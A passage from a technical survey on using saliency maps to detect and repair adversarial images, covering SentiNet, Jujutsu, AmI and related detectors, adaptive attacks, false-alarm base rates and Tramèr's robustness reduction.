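| Edit | Weight of the map | Clean images flagged | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner |
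|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | 0.1 | 5.2% | 18.4% | 30.4% |
| Map only | 0.5 | 30.5% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Mean subtraction | 0 | 6.3% | 82.8% | 63.8% |
| Mean subtraction and map | 0.1 | 6.3% | 82.8% | 69.6% |
| Colour reversal | 0 | 5.2% | 70.7% | 53.6% |
| Colour reversal and map | 0.1 | 5.7% | 69.5% | 47.8% |

Most of the detection comes from the preprocessing. Mean subtraction alone catches 82.8% of FGSM images and 63.8% of Carlini-Wagner images. Adding the map doesn't change detection of FGSM but raises detection of Carlini-Wagner to 69.6%. After colour reversal, adding the map lowers detection of both attacks.

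These differences are also small in absolute terms. Every Carlini-Wagner percentage for VGG-16 is a multiple of 1/69, which suggests a test set of 69 images. If so, the map gained four images after mean subtraction and lost four after colour reversal.

Higher weights catch more attacks, but largely because they change the labels of more images, both attacked and clean. On ResNet-50, the map alone at a weight of 0.5 flagged 77.2% of Carlini-Wagner images and 76.3% of clean ones, so it was nearly useless as a detector.

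Ye and colleagues call their method more general than feature squeezing, an earlier detector that simplifies the image, for instance by smoothing it, and checks whether the prediction changes. However, they compare the two at very different false-alarm rates. When the rates are similar, neither method is better on every attack. At a weight of 0.5, mean subtraction with the map flags 21.8% of clean images, and feature squeezing flags 21.4%. Mean subtraction then catches 85.1% of FGSM images, against 50.6% for feature squeezing, but only 78.3% of Carlini-Wagner images, against 91.5%.

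They point out that an attacker who knew about the colour reversal could work in a different colour space, and give this as a reason for adding the map. They did not run such an attack. They also left out their CIFAR-10 results, partly because the maps of such small images were poor.

### Removing the region

In *Rectifying adversarial inputs using XAI techniques*, Kao, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried to recover an adversarial image's correct label instead of rejecting the image. They assume that a perfect detector has already found the adversarial images. Their method computes a Grad-CAM map for the wrong label, deletes or blurs a random share of the pixels in the highlighted area, and classifies the edited image. It repeats this several times and uses the results to choose a label.

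They also tried iGOS, which searches for the mask that most lowers the wrong label's score and blurs the image where the mask is strong. The table gives the share of adversarial images that each method corrected, on a 15-class subset of ImageNet. The FGSM and PGD attacks used an $L_\infty$ budget.

| Edit | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete random pixels anywhere | 18% | 23% | 40% |
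| Delete pixels chosen by Grad-CAM | 19% | 25% | 39% |
| Blur the whole image | 15% | 29% | 17% |
| Blur pixels chosen by Grad-CAM | 42% | 43% | 61% |
| JPEG compression | 35% | 36% | 87% |
| Autoencoder | 64% | 71% | 71% |
| iGOS | 50% | 57% | 87% |
| JPEG compression, then iGOS | 73% | 93% | 95% |

Deleting the pixels that Grad-CAM highlights works no better than deleting pixels at random. Blurring them works better than blurring the whole image, but blurring the whole image also destroys far more of the original object. A fairer control would blur the same number of pixels in random places.

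iGOS does much better, although without JPEG compression it loses to the autoencoder on FGSM and PGD. It is also closer to a counter-attack than to an ordinary saliency map, because it optimises the edit directly against the wrong label. The samples were small here too, since most of the ImageNet figures fit test sets of fewer than 30 images per attack.

For diffuse perturbations, then, there is little evidence that Grad-CAM picks a better place to edit than chance.

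### Why a universal patch is hard to hide

Patches are a better target for this approach, particularly universal ones, which an attacker trains to work on any image. Suppose that the classifier's scores were simple sums of contributions from the patch and from the rest of the image. Let $b_i$ be the lead that the rest of image $i$ gives the correct label over the attacker's label, and let $p$ be the patch's contribution in the other direction. The patch fools the classifier on image $i$ only if

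$$p>b_i$$

An attacker who knows the image in advance needs a $p$ just above $b_i$, while a universal patch needs a $p$ above $b_i$ for nearly every image. If four images have leads of 2, 3, 4 and 10, a patch that fools all four must contribute more than 10, which is over five times the lead of 2 it has to overcome on the first image. Real networks don't add up contributions this neatly, but a universal patch still has to be strong enough for the hardest images it targets, so it will usually be the strongest evidence in the picture.

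Two defences, SentiNet and Jujutsu, look for an adversarial patch in the saliency map, then paste the highlighted region onto clean images to see whether it changes their labels too. This test is hard to evade, because a patch that didn't change those labels would also fail on many of the attacker's real targets.

Finding the patch is less certain, because a patch could in principle contribute a lot to the score and still have a small gradient.

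### SentiNet

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, built a detector that needs clean images but no examples of attacks. It works as follows:

1. Classify the image. Then divide it into segments with selective search, an algorithm that proposes regions from edges and patterns, and classify each segment. Keep the two most confident labels other than the predicted one.
2. Compute the Grad-CAM map for the predicted label, and keep the area where it exceeds 15% of its maximum. This area is the main mask.
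3. Make a mask for each of the other two labels in the same way, and subtract it from the main mask. This can remove, for example, a face that Grad-CAM highlighted along with the patch.
4. Paste the part of the image under each mask onto 100 clean images, and count how many take on the predicted label.
5. Fill the same shapes with random noise, paste them onto the clean images, and record the classifier's average confidence.
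6. Compare both numbers with those of ordinary clean images, and flag the image if they are unusual.

The noise in step 5 controls for the region's size. A large region cut from a harmless photograph can change many labels by covering the objects underneath. Noise of the same shape also covers them, so the classifier's confidence drops. A small adversarial patch changes many labels too, but noise of the same size leaves the confidence high.

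For step 6, SentiNet plots the two numbers for a set of clean images and fits a curve along the outer edge of the points. Some clean images still fall outside the curve, and SentiNet uses their average distance from it as the threshold. It flags a new image that lies outside the curve by more than this distance.

Chou and colleagues tested adversarial patches and two attacks that tamper with the network beforehand. One uses a trojan trigger, a pattern that activates a response planted in the network's weights. The other uses a backdoor, a pattern planted in the training data.

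| Attack | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan trigger, face recognition | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Backdoor, road signs | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Patch, ImageNet | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Two patches, ImageNet | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| Printed patch, video | 93.7% | 9.8% |

In the digital patch test of SentiNet, Brown and colleagues' "toaster" patch was placed at random positions on 400 images. The patch was large, covering about 25% of each image. It fooled VGG-16 on 338 images, and SentiNet detected 333 of those. The SentiNet paper attributes the poor result on road signs to a coarser Grad-CAM grid, which produced masks that included unrelated parts of the image.

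The printed patch appeared next to a banana in 541 video frames, and another 610 frames showed the banana alone. Frames of the same scene look much alike, so these amount to far fewer than 1,151 independent tests. The video does show that the method can work despite changes of angle and position. A majority vote over every ten frames was always correct.

SentiNet takes about 2.5 seconds per image, mostly because of selective search. Chou and colleagues consider this acceptable for face recognition but possibly too slow for driving.

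### Jujutsu

Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023), in *Jujutsu*, replace SentiNet's masks with a box of fixed size and add a repair stage. Detection has five steps:

1. Compute a SmoothGrad map for the predicted label.
2. Replace each value in the map with the average over a surrounding square of 51 by 51 pixels.
3. Find the peak of the averaged map, and draw a box of 102 by 102 pixels around it, which covers about 20% of the image.
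4. Paste the contents of the box onto two clean images, in each case over the area that matters least to that image's own label.
5. Flag the original image if both altered images take on its label.

The averaging in step 2 stops a single bright pixel from determining where the box goes. A patch produces a dense cluster of high values, which averaging reduces less than it reduces isolated pixels. In a test with patches covering 10% of the image, detection was 98.4% with the averaging and 91.9% without it.

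Pasting onto the least important area keeps the clean image's own object visible. Compared with pasting at random, it reduced the false-alarm rate from 2.9% to 1.6% and lowered the detection rate by less than one percentage point.

The box needs to be bigger than the patch. A patch that covers 7% of a 224-pixel image is 59 pixels wide, so a 102-pixel box contains all of it only if the peak lies within about 21 pixels of the patch's centre, horizontally and vertically. Widening the box to 122 pixels raised detection on ImageNet from 97.7% to 99.1%, but it also raised false alarms from 1.7% to 7.8%.

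Chen and colleagues trained patches of three sizes on each of four datasets. CelebA contains celebrities' faces, Places365 contains scenes, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. These are the detection results before the repair stage:

| Dataset | 5% patch | 6% patch | 7% patch | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 93.4% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 3.8–4.2% |
| Imagenette | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 8.1–9.2% |
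| CelebA | 69.1% | 95.2% | 99.1% | 0% |
| Places365 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 0.5–0.6% |

On average, Jujutsu detected 95.9% of adversarial images and flagged 3.3% of clean ones, so many of its alarms would be false if attacks were rare. Most false alarms came from photographs of objects, because the box can contain an entire small object. In one example, the box contained a Chihuahua, and the classifier labelled a picture of a wading bird "Chihuahua" once the dog was pasted into it. A box cut from a face contains only part of the face, which explains the lack of false alarms on CelebA.

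The patch's own success rate explains the 69.1% for the smallest CelebA patch. It fooled the classifier on only 83.2% of images, and step 5 requires it to work on two more images. If its successes are independent, the chance that it works on both is $0.832^2$, or 69.2%, even if the box always captures it. This is only a rough model, since the same calculation gives 88.5% for the smallest ImageNet patch, while Chen and colleagues measured 93.4%.

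When Jujutsu flags an image, the repair stage deletes some or all of the pixels in the box and fills the gap with a generative network, which generates plausible content from the surrounding pixels. If the model gives the repaired image the same label as before, Jujutsu treats the alarm as false. Otherwise it adopts the new label. When the whole box was deleted, false alarms fell to 0.7% on average, detection hardly changed, and about 80% of adversarial images got the correct label.

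Filling the gap with a generative network raised the rate of correct labels only slightly on ImageNet, from 75.2% with the gap left empty to 77.5%. The largest difference was on CelebA, where the rate rose from 48.1% to 64.6%.

Jujutsu also worked on a printed patch next to a phone. When the repair stage deleted a quarter of the box, Jujutsu detected 86.8% of the frames in which the patch fooled the classifier. It detected 95.9% when the repair stage deleted half or more. False alarms rose from 1.2% to 5.5% as more of the box was deleted. Chen and colleagues first enlarged the box to 142 pixels to suit the bigger patch, which a defender would not know to do in advance.

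### SentiNet in Chen and colleagues' test

Chen and colleagues also ran SentiNet on ImageNet, with patches covering 5% to 7% of the image. SentiNet detected 73.0% of adversarial images and flagged 7.7% of clean ones. Jujutsu, with its repair stage, detected 96.9% of adversarial images and flagged 1.7% of clean ones.

They blame SentiNet's subtraction of masks, which removes the patch from the mask if the map for another label also covers the patch. SentiNet also keeps the unsubtracted mask, so this can't be the whole explanation. The patches were also much smaller than the 25% patches in SentiNet's own tests, and the classifier was ResNet-50, whose last convolutional layer has a 7 by 7 grid. If they computed Grad-CAM at that layer, a 6% patch was less than two cells wide. Chou and colleagues had already had problems with a coarse grid on road signs.

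The developers of a competing method ran this comparison and chose Jujutsu's settings on ImageNet. Even so, SentiNet's 98.5% clearly doesn't carry over to small patches.

Using a fixed threshold on the map can fail more badly. Chen and colleagues tested Februus, a defence against trojan triggers that removes and fills in every area where the saliency exceeds a set value. On a dataset of faces, Februus restored the correct label for 0.2% of images with adversarial patches, while Jujutsu restored it for 37.3%.

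### Attackers who know the defence

Both teams attacked their own detectors. Chou and colleagues found that attackers who could change the whole image could shape its Grad-CAM map almost any way they wanted, but changes confined to a patch affected the map only near the patch. They also trained patches to fool the classifier while shrinking the highlighted area, and few patches did both.

Chen and colleagues trained patches to keep the SmoothGrad values inside the patch close to zero, but these patches lost nearly all their ability to fool the classifier. Patches designed to survive the repair stage were more effective, especially when the defender deleted only half of the box.

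These results support the argument about universal patches, but the attacks had limits. Chou and colleagues argued that attacks on the segmentation step would be hard, but did not test any. The attack on SmoothGrad was so slow that Chen and colleagues used 5 noisy copies instead of 50 while training the patch. The objective of this attack was also stricter than necessary, because a patch with some saliency can still evade the box if another part of the image scores higher.

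A simpler way to evade Jujutsu is to use a less reliable patch. Suppose that a patch works on a share $s$ of images, and that the box always captures it. By the rough calculation above, the share of all attempts that fool the classifier and escape detection is

$$s(1-s^2)$$

This is close to zero for a nearly perfect patch but reaches 38% when $s$ is about 0.58. Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest the formula is too pessimistic. One of their patches worked on 77% of images and went undetected in about 24% of cases, compared with the 41% that the formula's assumptions give. An attacker who can try repeatedly may still prefer a mediocre patch.

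SentiNet is less exposed to this, because it counts successes over 100 clean images. A patch that changes half of their labels would still stand out from ordinary photographs. Jujutsu could adopt a similar count, but it would have to run the classifier more times.

### Attacks outside the argument

An image-specific patch has to outweigh the evidence in only one photograph, so it can be weaker and may have no effect when a detector pastes it onto other images. Chou and colleagues describe such patches as an open problem for SentiNet.

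The saliency of smaller patches is also in doubt. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) describes the LaVAN attack as a counterexample to Brown and colleagues' claim that the patch becomes the most salient feature in the image. LaVAN patches are smaller than Brown and colleagues' and less reliable when moved or rotated, so they are less universal, which fits the argument.

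Untargeted attacks aim for any wrong label, so a pasted patch may produce a different wrong label on each image. Chen and colleagues tried repairing every image without the pasting test. This gave the correct label for 55% of adversarial images, but the false-alarm rate was 44%.

An attack can be split across several patches. SentiNet handled two copies of a universal patch well because each copy is effective by itself, and its masks covered both in 97.4% of cases. Chen and colleagues extended Jujutsu to repeat detection and repair until no suspicious region remained. The extended version detected over 96% of images with two or three patches, but the share that ended up with the correct label fell from 73% with two patches to 47% with three.

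Very large patches are hard to test because pasting one covers most of the clean image, whatever the patch contains. Chou and colleagues found that patches covering more than about 35% of the image could evade SentiNet if they were partly transparent, while still fooling the classifier 90% of the time. At that size it is unclear what counts as an attack, because a large picture of a real toaster would have the same effect.

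Diffuse perturbations have no compact region to move, and neither do adversarial textures, which can cover a whole surface. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes locating the suspicious region, then masking it or filling it in, as a common defence against physical attacks, and notes that earlier defences had been tested only on patches.

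### Newer patch defences

Removing a region doesn't depend on the patch being universal, so it may work on image-specific patches where pasting the region elsewhere fails. *Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) uses an explanation method called CRAFT, which breaks a network's activations for each class into recurring patterns, or concepts. For the two concepts that matter most for the predicted label, the defense blurs the 5% of pixels where each is most active, then classifies the image again. It does this to every image, with no separate step to detect an attack.

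On Imagenette, this recovered the correct label for 94% to 96% of images with patches covering 1% to 3% of the area. PatchCleanser, which tries masks in many positions without using a saliency map, did so for 90% to 92%.

Mehrotra and colleagues say that their method does not need to know the patch's size, but the blurred area still has to be large enough. Two concepts at 5% each can cover up to 10% of the image. When they reduced the setting from 5% to 2%, recovery fell to between 52% and 62%, with the largest patches worst affected. They did not test an adaptive attack.

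Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) have better evidence, in *SpaNN*, on image-specific patches and on several patches at once. They optimised patches of 32 by 32 pixels separately for each ImageNet photograph. One of the detectors they tested, Themis, looks for a dense area of activity in the network's first layer, covers it and checks whether the label changes. On roughly equal numbers of clean and successfully attacked images, its accuracy was 98% with one patch, 64% with two and 58% with four, presumably because the patches left uncovered could keep the label wrong.

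Their own detector, SpaNN, applies 20 thresholds to the first-layer activity instead of editing the image. It trains a small network on how the clusters of active units change from one threshold to the next. Its accuracy was about 97% for one, two or four patches. The standard version trains on examples of attacks, but a variant trained only on clean images, with random inputs in place of attacks, still reached about 94% on ImageNet.

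Neither study reran SentiNet or Jujutsu. Mehrotra and colleagues criticise SentiNet as vulnerable to adaptive attacks and Jujutsu as computationally demanding, but they compare their results only with PatchCleanser. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) argues that the lack of a benchmark dataset for patches is holding back a unified defence.

Certified defences don't need to find the patch, because they guarantee a correct answer for every patch within stated limits. Those limits can be demanding. *CertMask* (2025) allows a patch with any content in any position, but assumes that the defender knows its size. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks could get past many defences without such guarantees. The more resistant ones used complex or random components, or looked for properties that a patch must have to be effective.

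## Testing a detector before relying on it

A published detection rate comes from one set of images, attacks and settings, and an operator needs to know how well the detector will work under others. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most work, so an operator can drop a detector as soon as it fails one.

1. Fix the false-alarm rate, and compare all detection rates at that level.
2. Remove the map, and measure how much detection falls.
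3. Use attacks, perturbation budgets and datasets that had no part in building the detector.
4. Repeat the tests with other random seeds, settings and software.
5. Attack the detector and the classifier together.
6. Measure the cost per image.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Jujutsu, the patch detector that uses SmoothGrad, caught 95.9% of adversarial images on average and flagged 3.3% of clean ones. If one image in 10,000 were adversarial, a million images would include 100 adversarial ones, and the detector would flag about 96 of them. It would also flag about 33,000 of the 999,900 clean images, so only about one alarm in 345 would be real.

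In general, if a share $\pi$ of images is adversarial, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

The table gives this share for a detection rate of 95.9%. The last column uses the 0.7% false-alarm rate that Jujutsu reached with its repair stage.

| Adversarial images | Real alarms at 3.3% false alarms | Real alarms at 0.7% false alarms |
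|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 76% | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 23% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8% | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.29% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.029% | 0.14% |

When attacks are rare, catching more of them does little to raise the share of alarms that are real. If one image in 10,000 is an attack and 3.3% of clean images trigger false alarms, even a detector that caught every attack would raise about 330 false alarms for each real one. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one clean image in 10,400. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 31,000 clean images with no false alarms, about three times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set.

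The operator rarely knows what share of images are adversarial, and an attacker can change that share quickly. It therefore makes sense to choose a false-alarm rate based on how many alarms the operator can handle, then measure what share of adversarial images the detector catches at that rate. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) recommend reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false alarms, and preferably the full curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate.

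### Removing the map and changing the attacks

The second test is to run the detector without its map. When Ye and colleagues did this, mean subtraction alone caught as many FGSM images as it did with Grad-CAM. The version without the map needs its own threshold, set to give the same false-alarm rate, or the comparison means little. Another useful control is to run the same procedure with a different image's map. If detection is about as accurate, the map isn't contributing much. For a patch detector, the equivalent is to use a box of the same size in a random place.

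A detector can catch far fewer adversarial images from a new attack, even one not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt a detector that attaches a small network to one of the classifier's early layers, and it caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images. Against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. An attacker will choose whichever attack works best, so the lowest detection rate across attacks matters more than the average.

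Testing on a second dataset can reveal that a detector relies on a quirk of the first. One of the ten detectors in the same study used principal component analysis, which expresses images as a sum of standard patterns, and it worked on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner found that it worked because of the images' borders. MNIST digits are centered, so the outermost pixels are almost always exactly 0, and typical attacks brighten them slightly. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images.

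Saliency detectors could benefit from the same quirk. Gradient times input is zero at every black pixel, and the borders of MNIST images are normally black, so a nonzero value there suggests tampering regardless of what the classifier has learned. This may have helped ExAD get its perfect score on MNIST.

Attack settings also need to be the same for every detector in a comparison. Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 detectors of unfamiliar images against attacks with uniform settings and rated only two as even partly robust, although the attacks targeted only the classifier. Aldahdooh and colleagues released a framework for such comparisons that includes eight detectors of adversarial images and four datasets.

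### AmI

A detector called AmI shows what can happen when the remaining tests are run late. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018), Tao, Ma and colleagues presented it as a way to detect adversarial images of faces by explaining the classifier in terms of neurons rather than a map of pixels.

To find the neurons that respond to a nose, AmI replaces the nose in one photograph with other people's noses and records which neurons change most. It then pastes the original nose onto other faces and records which neurons change least. Neurons on both lists become "witnesses" for the nose. AmI finds witnesses for the eyes and mouth in the same way. It then runs a second copy of the network that strengthens the witnesses and weakens the other neurons, and flags an image if the two networks identify the face as different people.

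Tao and colleagues reported that AmI caught 94% of adversarial images across seven attacks, with 9.91% false alarms. Feature squeezing caught 55% with 23.32% false alarms. NeurIPS gave the paper a spotlight, which goes to about the top 3% of submissions.

The witnesses' contribution to AmI's detection was already unclear. Weakening the other neurons without strengthening the witnesses caught 89% of adversarial images on average, with 7.87% false alarms. Strengthening the witnesses alone caught only 8% and 19% in the two patch tests. The weakening step also crops the feature maps of non-witness neurons in the pooling layers and stretches them back to size. Because AmI had fewer than 20 witnesses per facial feature in any layer, this distorts nearly everything in those layers and may work much like a general-purpose edit. The published ablations don't include a version with randomly chosen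 witnesses, which would have been a good control.

Carlini replied a few months later with *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019), whose abstract is the single word "No." Carlini attacked only the face classifier, ignoring AmI, and kept trying new wrong labels until AmI let an image through. This eventually worked every time, so Carlini put the detection rate at 0%, below AmI's own false-alarm rate. The original paper had set no limit on the attacker, but Tao and colleagues told Carlini privately that they had meant to limit changes to 0.01 per pixel, about a third of the usual limit. The attack stayed within 0.01.

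The attacks behind the 0% took a median of 25 tries. If every try had the same independent chance of getting through, that chance was about 2.7%, so AmI would have caught about 97% of single attempts, close to the published 94%. The two results differ mainly in how many tries the attacker gets. An attacker with a copy of the detector can make as many as they like in private. Without a copy, they would typically set off two dozen alarms before succeeding, which an attentive operator might notice.

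### AmI with other settings and software

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, reran both studies and found that the results depend heavily on one setting. AmI replaces a witness neuron's activation $v$ with

$$v'=1.15\,v+\big(1-e^{-(v-m)/(\beta s)}\big)\,v$$

where $m$ is the minimum activation, $s$ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' activations in that layer, and $\beta$ controls the strengthening. A smaller $\beta$ strengthens more. If an activation is five standard deviations above the minimum, the formula multiplies it by 1.23 when $\beta$ is 60, by 1.61 when $\beta$ is 8 and by 1.78 when $\beta$ is 5.

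Tao and colleagues reported a $\beta$ of 60. With that value, Ma and Ye got much lower detection rates than the published ones, which they could match only by choosing a different $\beta$ for nearly every attack. "First" and "next" refer to the wrong label the attack targeted.

| Attack | Published | Rerun with $\beta=60$ | $\beta$ that matched the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first | 97% | 19% | 8 |
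| Patch, next | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

They infer that the original results came from tuning $\beta$ to each attack, which an operator can't do without knowing the attack in advance. A difference in software could also explain the gap.

Ma and Ye then defended AmI against Carlini, reporting that with $\beta=5$ it detects every image it had missed. This is unconvincing because they had only three such images, all of which had evaded the version with $\beta=60$. An attacker facing the version with $\beta=5$ would look for images that evade it.

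The new setting, $\beta=5$, also makes AmI flag too many images to be useful. It flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that the classifier had labelled correctly (92%), compared with 10 of 4,251 at $\beta=60$. These images were failed attacks, not untouched photographs. The two runs aren't fully comparable, because 1,320 of 6,705 images fooled the original classifier in the $\beta=5$ run and 13 of 4,264 did in the $\beta=60$ run, even though $\beta$ affects only the second copy of the network.

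Ma and Ye's finding that AmI also depends on the operating system and the deep-learning framework rests on very few images. With Caffe on Linux, AmI missed all four adversarial images. With PyTorch on a Mac, it detected two of four images of the same people. With PyTorch on Windows, two of these faces no longer fooled the classifier. Ma and Ye suspect that the Caffe and PyTorch versions of the face classifier differ in accuracy. If so, the test partly compares two classifiers. The effect of the operating system is especially uncertain because an earlier version of the study, *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (Ma, Ye and Mehnaz, 2023), describes the Caffe setup as running on Windows.

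AmI depends on whether two networks agree, and small numerical differences can change a label near a decision boundary. Other detectors' results can similarly vary with SmoothGrad's random noise or with the clean images someone selects for Jujutsu to paste onto. An operator can repeat the test with several random seeds, with each setting slightly raised and lowered, and on the software that will run in service, then report the range of results. The operator should choose the final settings before using the test images.

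### Attacking the detector and the classifier together

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers, and none withstood an attacker who knew how it worked. Five made the classifier no harder to fool, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets. Even against a strong attack not designed to evade them, six did much worse than reported. Keeping the detector's parameters secret gave little protection. In one test, an attacker who knew the design trained a substitute on different data and succeeded 98% of the time.

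Detectors that used another neural network to recognise adversarial images were the least effective. This counts against saliency detectors that train a network on maps, although none of the ten detectors tested used a saliency map. The most effective one ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and measured how much its answers varied. To evade it on CIFAR-10, the attacker had to make changes about five times as large, but people still couldn't see them.

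Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on that detector failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They worked out why, designed a better attack and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked fairly robust. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust, particularly when the detector's own developers designed the attack, as they did for ML-LOO, ExAD, SentiNet and Jujutsu. Publishing a detector's code lets other people attack it. Carlini could test AmI so quickly because its code was public, but seven of the ten detectors had no public code.

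For saliency detectors, the most relevant adaptive test is whether an attacker can choose the label and the map at the same time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, tried this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. They wanted each image to get a randomly chosen wrong label while keeping a map like that of the clean original. They attacked four kinds of map:

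- plain gradients;
- CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, which gives essentially the same map on networks like these;
- maps from a separate network trained to produce them;
- masks found by searching for the region that matters most to the label.

The attack produced the chosen label for 96% to 100% of images, with an average confidence of at least 0.98. An ordinary attack, which doesn't try to control the map, succeeded every time, so controlling the map lowered the success rate by at most 4 percentage points. The maps also stayed close to the originals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues reduced each map to its highlighted area, then divided the overlap between the original and attacked areas by their combined area. The average was above 0.5 for all four kinds of map and above 0.9 for the trained network's maps. Results were similar for a skin lesion classifier that had won a competition.

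They suggest that this works because a map describes only part of what determines the label, so an attacker can change the map and the label separately.

The attack could also evade a detector. Feature squeezing with a simple smoothing filter caught 97% to 99% of both ordinary adversarial images and those made to preserve the saliency map. When the attack was adapted to the filter, detection fell to 17% for one kind of map and 3% for another, and the maps still resembled the originals.

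This experiment is limited evidence about detection because it measured how similar the maps were and did not run a saliency detector, which might pick up differences that an overlap of 0.5 allows. Compared with an ordinary attack, the map-preserving attack increased similarity least for plain gradient maps. Images made to preserve one kind of map often failed to preserve another, so a detector that combines different kinds is harder to evade, as ExAD's results also suggest. The attacker could also change every pixel, which a patch attacker can't do.

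### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

A failed attack is weak evidence that a detector is robust, so it helps to have a way to judge a detection claim without running an attack. Tramèr (2021) provides one in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, which proves that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier.

Treat the classifier and detector as one system $D$, which gives each image either a label or the answer "reject". Let $d(x,z)$ be the distance between two images in some norm. The system is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on an image $x$ with true label $y$ if it meets two conditions:

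- $D(x)=y$, so the system neither rejects nor mislabels the clean image.
- For every $z$ with $d(x,z)\le\epsilon$, $D(z)$ is either $y$ or "reject".

Now build a classifier $C$ that always gives a label. For an image $z$, it works as follows:

1. If $D$ gives $z$ a label, output that label.
2. If $D$ rejects $z$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that $D$ doesn't reject, and output its label.
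3. If there is no such image, guess.

The claim is that whenever $D$ is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on $x$, $C$ gives the correct label to every $z$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$.

Suppose first that $D$ gives $z$ a label. Since $z$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, the second condition allows only $y$ or "reject", so the label is $y$.

Now suppose that $D$ rejects $z$. The search can't come back empty, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ and $D$ labels it. The search may find a different image $z'$, but the triangle inequality gives

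$$d(x,z')\le d(x,z)+d(z,z')\le\frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

So $D(z')$ must also be $y$ or "reject". The search accepts only images that $D$ labels, so the output is $y$. This covers every case, so $C$ is robust at $\epsilon/2$ on at least as many images as $D$ is at $\epsilon$.

A one-dimensional case shows why the distance halves. Suppose $x$ is at 0 and $\epsilon$ is 8, and $D$ gives the correct label between $-3$ and 3, rejects everything else up to a distance of 8, and gives a wrong label beyond that. If the attacker moves the image to 4, the search covers 0 to 8 and can find only correct labels. If the attacker moves it to 5, the search covers 1 to 9 and may find a wrong label just past 8.

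The search in step 2 would take far too long for real images, so this isn't a practical way to build a classifier. Tramèr argues that the result should still surprise us, because nobody has found a way to make classifiers much more robust by giving them more computing time. The evidence suggests that they lack training data instead, and this construction doesn't need any more of it. That is a judgement about current methods and could turn out to be wrong.

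Certified defences, whose robustness is proven, offer some support for Tramèr's argument that a robust detector can be turned into a similarly robust, though inefficient, classifier at half the attack distance. The best certified classifier Tramèr found had 39% robust accuracy at a distance of 4/255, close to the 37% of a certified detector at 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%.

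Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting any image within $\epsilon/2$ of one that the classifier labels differently. This detector may reject many clean images.

### Comparing a claim with current robust accuracy

To apply the result, one needs the share of images on which a detector is robust. Studies rarely report this, but Tramèr gives a lower bound:

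$$\text{robust accuracy with detection}\ \ge\ 1-(\text{false-alarm rate}+\text{miss rate}+\text{classifier's error rate})$$

Suppose a CIFAR-10 detector reportedly catches 95% of attacks at 16/255 with 1% false alarms, and its classifier mislabels 5% of clean images. If those detection results held against every attack, there would be a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least $1-(0.01+0.05+0.05)$, or 89%, at 8/255.

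No known classifier comes close to that. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the results of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack. The best of them set a standard for detectors at twice the distance:

| Dataset and norm | Detector's budget | Best robust accuracy at half that budget |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 16/255 | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 1.0 | 87.28% |
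| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ | 8/255 | 62.12% |

These figures are upper bounds and depend on the attack. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports 78.21% accuracy under PGD and 75.28% under AutoAttack for the same CIFAR-10 model.

Many CIFAR-10 detectors report results at 8/255, so checking them requires a classifier's accuracy at 4/255. The leaderboard doesn't list that figure, but for the top model it must lie between 75.28%, the model's accuracy at 8/255, and 93.6%, its accuracy on clean images. Halving the budget makes a large difference for one fast training method in *SORA* (2026), which scored 48.6% at 8/255 and 66.9% at 4/255, though a stronger model has less room to improve.

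Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. Most of those studies had tried only fixed attacks. One of the other two detectors was the only one of the 14 based on attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps. Its claim was believable because it implied only 30% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation size of 2/255.

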